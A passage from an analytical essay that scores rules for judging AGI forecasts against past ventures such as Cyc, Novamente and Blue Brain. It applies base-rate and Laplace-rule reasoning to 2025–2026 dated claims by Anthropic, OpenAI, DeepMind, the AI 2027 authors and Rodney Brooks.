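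The table tests eight rules on four failures and three successes. The failures are Novamente's 2007 date for AGI, Adaptive A.I.'s projection of 2005, Cyc's goals for 2001, and Markram's 2009 promise of a human brain. The successes are the team that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, DeepMind at its founding, and OpenAI's programme of training ever larger language models. Success here means a major advance in AI, since neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had built an undisputed AGI by 2026. For OpenAI, the table tests only the narrow claim that models would keep improving as they got larger, a trend OpenAI had measured by 2020.

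| Rule | Failures caught (of 4) | ImageNet team, early 2012 | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2020 | First favoured deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the success rate of earlier projects with the same aim | 4 | Reject | Reject | Depends on the class | Never clearly |
| Distrust a date that holds only if money arrives | 1 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Never |
| Reject a claim if staff or computing power is far too small for it | 4 | Keep | Reject | Keep | Never |
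| Ask for steady gains on a test the team did not design | 4 | Keep, narrowly | Reject | Keep | 2011–2012 |
| Reject a plan with a step that nobody knows how to do | 4 | Keep | Reject | Keep | 2012 for images, 2020 for language |
| Discount claims from people who need outside money | 4 | Keep | Reject | Reject | Never |
| Follow the majority of experts | 4 | Reject | Reject | Experts divided | After 2012 |
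| Believe a date only if a measured trend reaches the goal by then | 4 | Reject | Reject | Keep | 2017–2020 |
| Reject everything | 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Never |

Predicting failure every time gets four of the seven cases right. Starting from the base rate and following the experts do no better, so correctly predicting the failures is not evidence of insight. The base-rate rule also gives different answers about OpenAI depending on the comparison group, because no company that wanted to build AGI had succeeded, but making language models larger had worked repeatedly.

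A rule to distrust dates that depend on funding flags only Novamente. Voss and Markram attached no such condition to their forecasts in the table, and both were wrong. A funding condition makes a forecast harder to test, but it also shows what the date depends on, so the lack of one is not a sign that a forecast is reliable.

Discounting forecasts from people who need money has a stronger basis. Flyvbjerg argues that the planning fallacy is only half the explanation for bad forecasts, and that promoters also deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win funding. A consultant he interviewed had been told by an engineer that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman debated this and agreed that both causes operate, and that deception matters more as the money and political pressure increase. Flyvbjerg calls the result "survival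 of the unfittest", because a funder who compares such proposals will tend to choose the most exaggerated ones.

The rule still can't separate good projects from bad ones, because nearly everyone who attempts an expensive project needs money, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It works better as a reason to discount a claim than to reject it. A narrower version that applied only during a funding campaign would not have covered Markram's TED talk, which he gave five months before the EU announced its competition.

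Three rules get six cases right. The first compares a project's resources with its claim. Novamente had three full-time staff, Voss had one desktop computer, and Markram's model had to grow more than eight-million-fold. Cyc started when AI researchers' computers ran at about 1 MIPS, a millionth of even Moravec's earliest estimate for a brain. The rule's weakness is that nobody knows how many people or operations AGI needs. It rejects DeepMind because DeepMind, like Novamente, was a small company making a very large claim.

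The second rule, which requires gains on an outside test, would have rejected all four failures because none of those teams had such gains when it made its promise. The number of facts in Cyc or neurons in Blue Brain would not have counted. The rule accepts the ImageNet team only because neural networks had recently improved on handwritten digits and speech. If it required earlier gains on photographs, it would reject the team and score five.

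The third rule is to check whether the plan contains a step that nobody knows how to do. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar distinction between "grind", where hard work is enough, and "insight", where somebody needs a new idea. Project managers can often estimate fairly well how long grind will take, at least for other people's projects. In 2014, the example of insight that Armstrong and colleagues gave was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was then unsolved. They asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. Counting the mathematicians studying it would not have given a date.

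Teams often deny that they are missing an insight, as Voss did in 2005 when he said that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. An outsider could have asked for a small working example of each step in a team's plan. No program had gone from animal-like learning to human language, learned about the world by reading, or run on the measured wiring of even a mouse's brain. The ImageNet team didn't depend on an undemonstrated step like these, since it used mostly old ideas with more data and computing power.

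These three rules agree on every case, so the record cannot show which is best. They also did no better than believing modest claims and doubting grand ones, which would have scored six too. The ImageNet team and the OpenAI researchers made modest claims, while the other five projects made enormous ones. If the claim under test had been OpenAI's larger aim of building AGI, all three rules would have rejected it in 2020.

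Following the experts also has a weakness in principle. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of conditions under which experts judge well, including repeated tasks, objective analysis and feedback. AGI forecasters predict a single event and may wait decades for feedback. The surveyed experts were right to expect no AGI in the 2010s, but many have since been slow to notice how fast AI is improving.

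Extrapolation works only for some measured trends. A trend in one method's results does not predict a change of method. Extending the line through the winning error rates from ImageNet's first two years would have given about 23.5 percent for 2012, but the deep network reached 15.3 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. The growth of computing power passes this test fairly well because it depends on many companies and engineers, though it may require a market economy. The results of a three-year-old contest fail it because a single team could change them, as one team did.

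### From ten failures to a probability

A base rate of zero does not mean that success is impossible. None of the ten authors and teams in the 2007 book on AGI has built one. If each had the same chance p of success, and the cases were independent, the chance of ten failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, the 95 percent upper bound:

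p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. For a single best estimate, Laplace's rule of succession treats every success rate as equally likely before any evidence arrives. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12,

or about 8 percent. The same assumption gives a very different answer for the whole field. After n failures, the chance that at least one of k new teams succeeds is k / (n + k + 1). For twenty new teams it is 20/31, or about 65 percent, although each team separately has only an 8 percent chance. An outsider could therefore sensibly doubt every AGI company and still expect one of them to succeed.

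Now suppose one of the teams shows steady gains on an outside test, and that such gains are five times as likely in projects that will succeed as in those that will fail. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of success rise from 1:11 to 5:11, a probability of 5/16, or 31 percent. The factor of five is an assumption, and the choice of reference class matters just as much, as the table shows.

| Reference class | Successes | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound | With gains, factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
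|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente, Adaptive A.I. and Cyc | 0 of 3 | 20% | 63% | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| Authors and teams in the 2007 book | 0 of 10 | 8% | 26% | 15% | 31% | 48% |
| AGI projects active in 2020 | 0 of 72 | 1.4% | 4.1% | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| The same 72, counting DeepMind and OpenAI as successes | 2 of 72 | 4% | 8.5% | 8% | 17% | 30% |

The three ventures that missed their dates get the highest estimate because three failures are too few to move Laplace's rule far from its starting point of one half. The 72 projects get a low estimate partly because many of them were too young in 2020 to have succeeded or failed. Kahneman and Tversky warned that a broad class provides more data but mixes cases that have little in common, while a narrow class may contain too few cases to cover the range of possible results.

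The ten cases were not independent either. Most of the teams worked in the same years with the same slow computers, and one shared obstacle could have stopped them all. If the ten cases provide only as much information as two independent ones, the upper bound rises from 26 to 78 percent and Laplace's estimate from 8 to 25 percent.

The seven cases seem to support a factor of about five, but that figure depends on which failures are counted. All three successful projects eventually showed gains on outside tests, and none of the four failures had any when it made its promise. Laplace's rule turns these counts into probabilities of 4/5 for the successes and 1/6 for the failures, a ratio of 4.8. The counts leave out methods that did well on tests without leading to general AI, such as the support vector machines that competed with neural networks on handwritten digits. Adding two such cases to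 the failures raises the second probability to 3/8 and lowers the factor to about 2, which would raise an 8 percent chance only to about 16 percent.

A project's lack of test results is weaker evidence than steady gains would be. Suppose half of the projects that will succeed show steady gains early, compared with a tenth of those that will fail. Gains then multiply the odds of success by five, while their absence multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. For DeepMind in 2010, which had no results, this lowers the estimate from 8 to 5 percent. Once its programs had beaten human players at video games and Go, the estimate would have been 31 percent or more. On these assumptions, an investor in 2010 was right to think DeepMind would probably fail but wrong to treat its chance as zero.

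### Rules chosen after the results

Flyvbjerg lists hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as predictable, among the ten most important biases in project planning. Armstrong and colleagues say people also misremember their own predictions as correct. They recommend judging an old forecast only by what people knew at the time, which is hard for anyone who already knows that neural networks became the dominant approach.

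Hindsight also creates a statistical problem. A rule that decided each of the seven cases by tossing a coin would get at least six right with probability

(7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 8/128 ≈ 6 percent.

A single rule would have a 6.25 percent chance of scoring six or more by luck. If eight such rules were tested, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)⁸, or about 40 percent. With twenty rules it is about 72 percent. People have proposed far more than eight rules for judging technology, and the ones they still repeat are likely to be those that fit the famous cases.

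The cases have the same weakness. DeepMind is on the list because it succeeded. The list would omit a company that looked just as promising in 2010, improved on public tests for several years and then closed, so nobody can tell how often the best rules would have predicted success for a project that failed. Terms such as "steady" and "far too small" can also be reinterpreted once the result is known.

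A fairer test is to publish forecasts first and score them later without changing them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done this since 1 January 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), he judges that his forecasts on self-driving cars, AI and space travel held up well, though they were slightly too optimistic. He estimates separately how fast research, publicity, deployment and economic change move. The record supports his caution about deployment, but he grades himself, and many of his forecasts give the earliest year in which something could happen. Such a forecast fails only if the event happens before that year, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens.

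### Whether any rule of 2005 would have picked the winner

An outsider in 2005 could have used several of these rules to reject Voss's and Goertzel's dates. Picking neural networks as the method that would succeed was much harder, and arguably no rule of the time would have led to that choice.

On the evidence available in 2006, the forecasting rule that later worked best would have led an outsider to back decision trees over neural networks. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) tested ten learning methods, including neural networks, on several problems. As FastML quotes the result, boosted decision trees were the best overall and random forests a close second. Both methods combine many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by a series of simple questions. The researchers trained every method on only 5,000 examples, although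 one problem had more than 500,000 available. Neural networks later showed their advantage on much larger data sets, so the test gave little information about the conditions that suited them best.

Neural networks also had a poor record before they succeeded. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks counts about sixty years from the first mathematical neurons of 1943 to modern systems, though 1943 to 2012 is closer to seventy. He notes that people declared the method dead "many times along the way". A rule strict enough to abandon most dead ends after twenty years would have abandoned neural networks too.

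Following the best-qualified people would not have helped either. In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they expected ten researchers to make a significant advance towards machines that use language, form concepts or improve themselves. One of the four was Claude Shannon, and another had designed a major IBM computer. They had solved hard problems before, and they divided this one into sensible parts. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted that its optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus was right. However, he also claimed that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, which they now do.

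There were reasons to favour neural networks in 2005, but each applied to other projects too. Networks loosely resembled the brain, but so did Numenta's software, and Blue Brain's model resembled it much more closely. The most promising reason came from Moravec's work in the 1990s: if a lack of computing power was the main obstacle to AI, a forecaster should prefer general learning methods that could use more of it. This would have ruled out Cyc, whose knowledge people entered by hand. It would have left neural networks alongside evolutionary search, decision trees and several other methods, and nobody had yet measured which would keep improving as data and computing power grew by factors of thousands.

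A shortlist is still useful to someone who can support several teams, or who wants to forecast the field without naming a winner. Legg made that kind of forecast in 2009, when he expected deep belief networks or one of several similar methods to provide what AGI needed.

In January 2018, half a year after the transformer paper, Brooks still could not name the method, despite 42 years in the field. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reprints his forecast that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He had also said that researchers had already published the key paper. He counts the forecast as correct because large language models succeeded in 2023, but a stricter grader might mark it wrong because these models are themselves a form of deep learning. When he asks himself whether he saw language models coming, he answers "No and yes".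 He had the date roughly right but not the method.

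## What the tests say about AI companies' claims in 2026

In 2005 nobody could tell which method would lead to general AI. By 2025 the largest AI companies all relied on big neural networks, and much of their disagreement with critics was about dates. Three of the dates the companies gave have passed, and the others fall between 2027 and 2029.

### The companies' dated forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made three forecasts in a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He repeated the most ambitious one in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI announced two goals in an October 2025 livestream, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. It reviewed its progress eleven months later in *Research acceleration*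 (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported Demis Hassabis's expectation for AGI. The last forecast in the table comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

| Who and when | Goal | Date | Condition or hedge | Measure | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | None | None given | Missed |
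| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | "May be" | None given | Not reached on time, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models equal to Nobel Prize winners in many fields, able to do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | Past trends continue; 70 to 80 percent confident | None given | Open |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI", his name for the same goal | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Scaling laws continue | None given | Open |
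| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated "AI research intern" | September 2026 | None reported | OpenAI's own | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Since 2026, may slow or stop for safety | None published | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None reported | Proposes a test | Open |
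| OpenAI, November 2026 | An avalanche of advances in pretraining, made by AI | As soon as 2027 | "Conceivably" | None given, though its loss record could serve | Open |

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be hard to dispute, but failure would settle much less, since a system could do nearly all paid work without being able to make a discovery like Einstein's. OpenAI's remark about pretraining is almost impossible to disprove, because it only calls an event conceivable, and a conceivable event can still be very unlikely.

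Amodei's date for powerful AI has stayed about the same so far. In March 2025 he expected it in two to four years, and 15 months later he expected it in one or two. Markram, by contrast, kept predicting a simulated human brain in about ten years. In June 2026 Amodei also made his forecast conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold. He writes that these laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive abilities, but the published laws predict only a model's error. They could hold for two more years without producing an AI that matches a Nobel-level scientist.

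### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. For the software industry as a whole, his forecast was far off. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude said AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the forecast to be right.

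His forecast was closer to right for Anthropic's own code. In the autumn of 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer pressed him. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, put AI's share of merged code (code added to the shared codebase) at only about 50 percent. Redwood based this estimate on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. Counting single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90 percent, but few listeners would have understood the claim to include them.

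Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026, 14 months after the interview, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The count misses some of Claude's code, so the real share may already have been near 90 percent.

Amodei's forecast therefore missed its date, but a sceptic who dismissed it would have been more wrong about the following year than he was. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes saving the quotation in a calendar for a year with the intention of mocking it. On review, it concludes that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified.

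### From more code to faster research

The share of code that AI writes says little about how much faster research is going. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, tried to get from one to the other. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the rest of their work has not sped up at all, a standard economic formula gives

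U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code, β the share of time spent coding, and U the increase in what a researcher gets done. AI progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses another researcher's estimate that labour counts with an exponent of about 0.55, so the whole research effort would run 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

Both results hold only if a line of Claude's code is worth as much as a line written by hand. An earlier METR experiment suggests that programmers with AI may write 1.8 times as many lines for the same job. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 lowers the two results to about 2.1 and 1.5. Kwa's best guess for each researcher is about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the speed-up of its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, which fits these numbers.

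Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own progress and found no significant one, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Although AI wrote most of the company's production code, the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

A few weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help offset something else that was slowing progress, or if the effect is very new. Until DeepMind publishes new measurements, the October finding deserves more weight,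 because it came from measurements and an AI company has little to gain by announcing it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's research intern is the only goal in the table that a company says it has reached on time. OpenAI defines it as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own. But in the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

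A human intern needs help too, so the claim is believable on this modest definition. But OpenAI chose the definition and collected the data, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. The nearest outside check is Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Employers expect less of interns than of employees, so these results are consistent with OpenAI's claim, but they show how far the models are from working alone.

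### The 2028 researcher under all eight rules

The goal for March 2028 is much harder. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. The table tests this forecast against the eight rules from the historical cases.

| Rule | Evidence on an automated researcher by March 2028 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the success rate of earlier projects with the same aim | Nobody has built one, but OpenAI reports meeting its previous goal | Depends on the class |
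| Distrust a date that holds only if money arrives | No reported funding condition | Keep |
| Reject a claim if staff or computing power is far too small for it | A $1.4 trillion computing plan | Keep |
| Ask for steady gains on a test the team did not design | Fast gains on METR's software tasks, but below employee standard in Epoch AI's test | Keep, narrowly |
| Reject a plan with a step that nobody knows how to do | No AI has reliably chosen good research questions | Reject |
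| Discount claims from people who need outside money | OpenAI's plan needs enormous sums | Reject |
| Follow the majority of experts | The LEAP panel's median for AGI, a broader goal, is 2050; Lifland's group expects automated AI researchers in 2027 | Experts divided |
| Believe a date only if a measured trend reaches the goal by then | Task length may reach weeks or months, but it does not measure the choice of questions | Reaches only part of the goal |

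The trend in the last row comes from METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026, and the length has recently doubled about every four months. Two more years at that rate would bring six doublings:

12 × 2⁶ = 768 hours,

or about 19 working weeks. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, the figure for March 2028 would be about 130 hours, or three weeks. Either would make a very useful assistant. But whoever sets the tests has already decided what the task is, so the trend can't show when a model will pick worthwhile tasks for itself.

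Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement by finding 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and asking models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model in April 2026 to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

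In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the method did not transfer well to full-sized models. Epoch AI saw a similar limit. The models it studied reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

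Mathematics provides the best evidence that this limit could soon be overcome. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used as their example of a problem that needs insight. AI can therefore supply at least some of the insights that forecasters used to think only humans could have. Still, the hypothesis was already a famous, precisely stated question, and a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a researcher who studies how to train AI models has to decide which vague idea deserves a month of expensive computing time.

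In the seven historical cases, the rules about resources, outside tests and unknown steps always led to the same conclusion. They conflict for OpenAI, which has the money and test results that Novamente and Adaptive A.I. lacked, but whose goal still includes a step that nobody has shown to work. The evidence is good enough to expect far better research assistants by 2028, but not to plan on an independent researcher by March of that year.

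### AI 2027, scored by its authors

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave critics far more to check than any company did. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

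The individual results vary a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104 percent of the speed predicted in the group's model, but 66 percent of the speed in its published graph, which contained an error.

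The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. If they all count equally, the average speed is 75 percent and the median 84 percent. To their credit, the authors prefer the lower, less flattering figure that gives computing power less weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about that subject.

A critic at Second Thoughts objected that 65 percent is too generous, because it mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17 percent of what they had predicted. This is a serious objection, because the scenario's leap to superintelligence depends on AI accelerating AI research. The scenario predicted a 1.9-fold acceleration by the end of 2026. Kwa's calculation gives about 1.5 to 1.8 for Anthropic in mid-2026, which is not far behind, but DeepMind's own finding suggests much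 less.

If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted speed, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Another of their milestones looks unlikely to be met on time. At the scenario's speed, AI would complete three-week coding tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. In the spring, a model managed tasks of 3.1 hours. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by December, a tenth of three working weeks.

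The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the group's models before publication, had expected a longer wait because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. All three authors it tracked moved towards this view during 2025, but two moved back in early 2026. Even then Eli Lifland, one of those two, put full automation of coding in the early 2030s. By November his group forecast automated AI researchers for 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but an estimate that moves by several years within one year can easily move again.

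### The sceptics' forecasts

Rodney Brooks has sometimes judged his own forecasts less strictly than the companies' claims. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco now "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he doesn't count his forecast as wrong, because Waymo's remote staff give the cars instructions when they get stuck. In 2025 he created a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted one but depend on hidden human help.

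He is right that the companies had promised cars that need no help. But his forecast, as worded, was too pessimistic. It did not mention remote staff, and he added the category seven years later. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), and a passenger who finds nobody in the driver's seat would call the taxi driverless.

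Most of Brooks's other cautious dates have held. He predicted that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and aimed for ten by the end of 2026. For this forecast he counts taxis with remote helpers, which makes it harder for him to be right. He also expected electric cars to make up less than 30 percent of US sales until at least 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 percent. He has already marked both forecasts as correct, the taxi one about 18 months early. Both look likely to hold, but they should not be scored until their dates arrive.

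Brooks has been less reliable on language models. In January 2026 he praised coding assistants as real progress in a "narrow use field". Within the year, general-purpose models had solved famous problems in mathematics, so "narrow" no longer fits. Some of his new forecasts are also hard to grade. He expects the dexterity of working robots to remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036, but gives no task or score for testing this. A company's promise of "impressive" hands by 2036 would be hard to grade for the same reason.

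Redwood's October 2025 post argued for later dates. It put the median date for fully automated research engineering at the leading company around the start of 2032, but treated a date before 2029 as plausible. It argued that AI could write 90 percent of the code without making engineers even twice as productive, because AI makes large amounts of low-value code easy to produce. The post also predicted that Anthropic would reach that 90 percent 9 to 15 months after Amodei's interview, instead of three to six months.

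That prediction was close, judging by Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent after 14 months. The productivity guess may have been too low, since Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, or about two after the correction for longer code. DeepMind's result supports the broader argument that the share of AI-written code is a poor guide to progress. But none of this evidence points to 2032 in particular. The post gives no calculation for that year, so the date is an informed opinion, as most of the companies' dates are.

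### Whether the ventures of the 2000s are a fair comparison

People who reject the comparison can point to results that no AGI company had in 2005. Today's general-purpose models are working products with paying customers. Outside groups such as METR and Epoch AI test the models and publish unflattering results as well as good ones. OpenAI's planned $1.4 trillion for computing is 280,000 times the annual budget Goertzel wanted for his artificial toddler. Solved mathematical problems are even stronger evidence, because a checked proof is correct regardless of who paid for the work.

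Amodei also argues from his own experience. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would help people program and earn billions of dollars. Both happened. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". But a two-year error matters a great deal when the next goal is one or two years away. If he wrote those early forecasts down, publishing them would make his argument much stronger.

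Those who think the comparison is fair see the same incentives today. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* reports that Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. A company selling shares benefits when investors believe powerful AI is near. Redwood made this point about Amodei's claim that his code forecast had come true. If Flyvbjerg and Kahneman are right about deception, today's larger budgets make the problem worse.

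The goals keep changing too. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how recursive self-improvement became the popular term after Anthropic's report on its own engineers. AGI, powerful AI, an automated researcher and recursive self-improvement overlap, but each has a different threshold, and a company can emphasise whichever looks closest. Brooks, who has worked in AI for fifty years, calls the present hype the craziest he has seen. He writes that in every earlier cycle, people assumed the technology of the moment would eventually deliver every ability they wanted.

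A deliberate slowdown for safety could now also excuse a missed date. In September 2026 Amodei called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work that it can't make safe, and that summer it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident. These may be very good reasons for delay. But unless the companies record how long they paused and what they stopped, a missed date would be uninformative, much as it was when Goertzel lacked funding. OpenAI did publish such a record for its summer pause, including how much computing power its researchers moved to other models.

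The ventures of the 2000s are a poor guide to whether today's methods work, because those ventures used other methods and had almost no results. They are more useful as evidence of how founders choose dates. A closer comparison for that purpose is self-driving cars, where rich companies with working prototypes also made dated promises. Brooks collected 20 forecasts that executives in the industry had made by 2017. Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his strict definition none had come true. Laplace's rule would give the next such forecast a chance of

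(0 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 5 percent.

This is too low to use as a general estimate, because all 18 forecasts depended on the same technology and Brooks allows no remote help. Waymo did eventually build a taxi service that many people use, so the executives were much more wrong about the timing than about whether it was possible.

The results for *AI 2027* suggest roughly how large the correction should be. Progress at 65 percent of the expected speed takes 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as long, close to the 1.64 for the students who underestimated how long their theses would take. Multiplying the companies' waiting times by 1.54 moves OpenAI's automated researcher from March 2028 to about mid-2029. Amodei's original range for powerful AI becomes spring 2028 to spring 2031, and Hassabis's range for AGI becomes late 2029 to mid-2031. These dates assume that the companies' methods can reach the goals at all.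 Voss's forecast of 2005 would still have been wrong after a similar correction.
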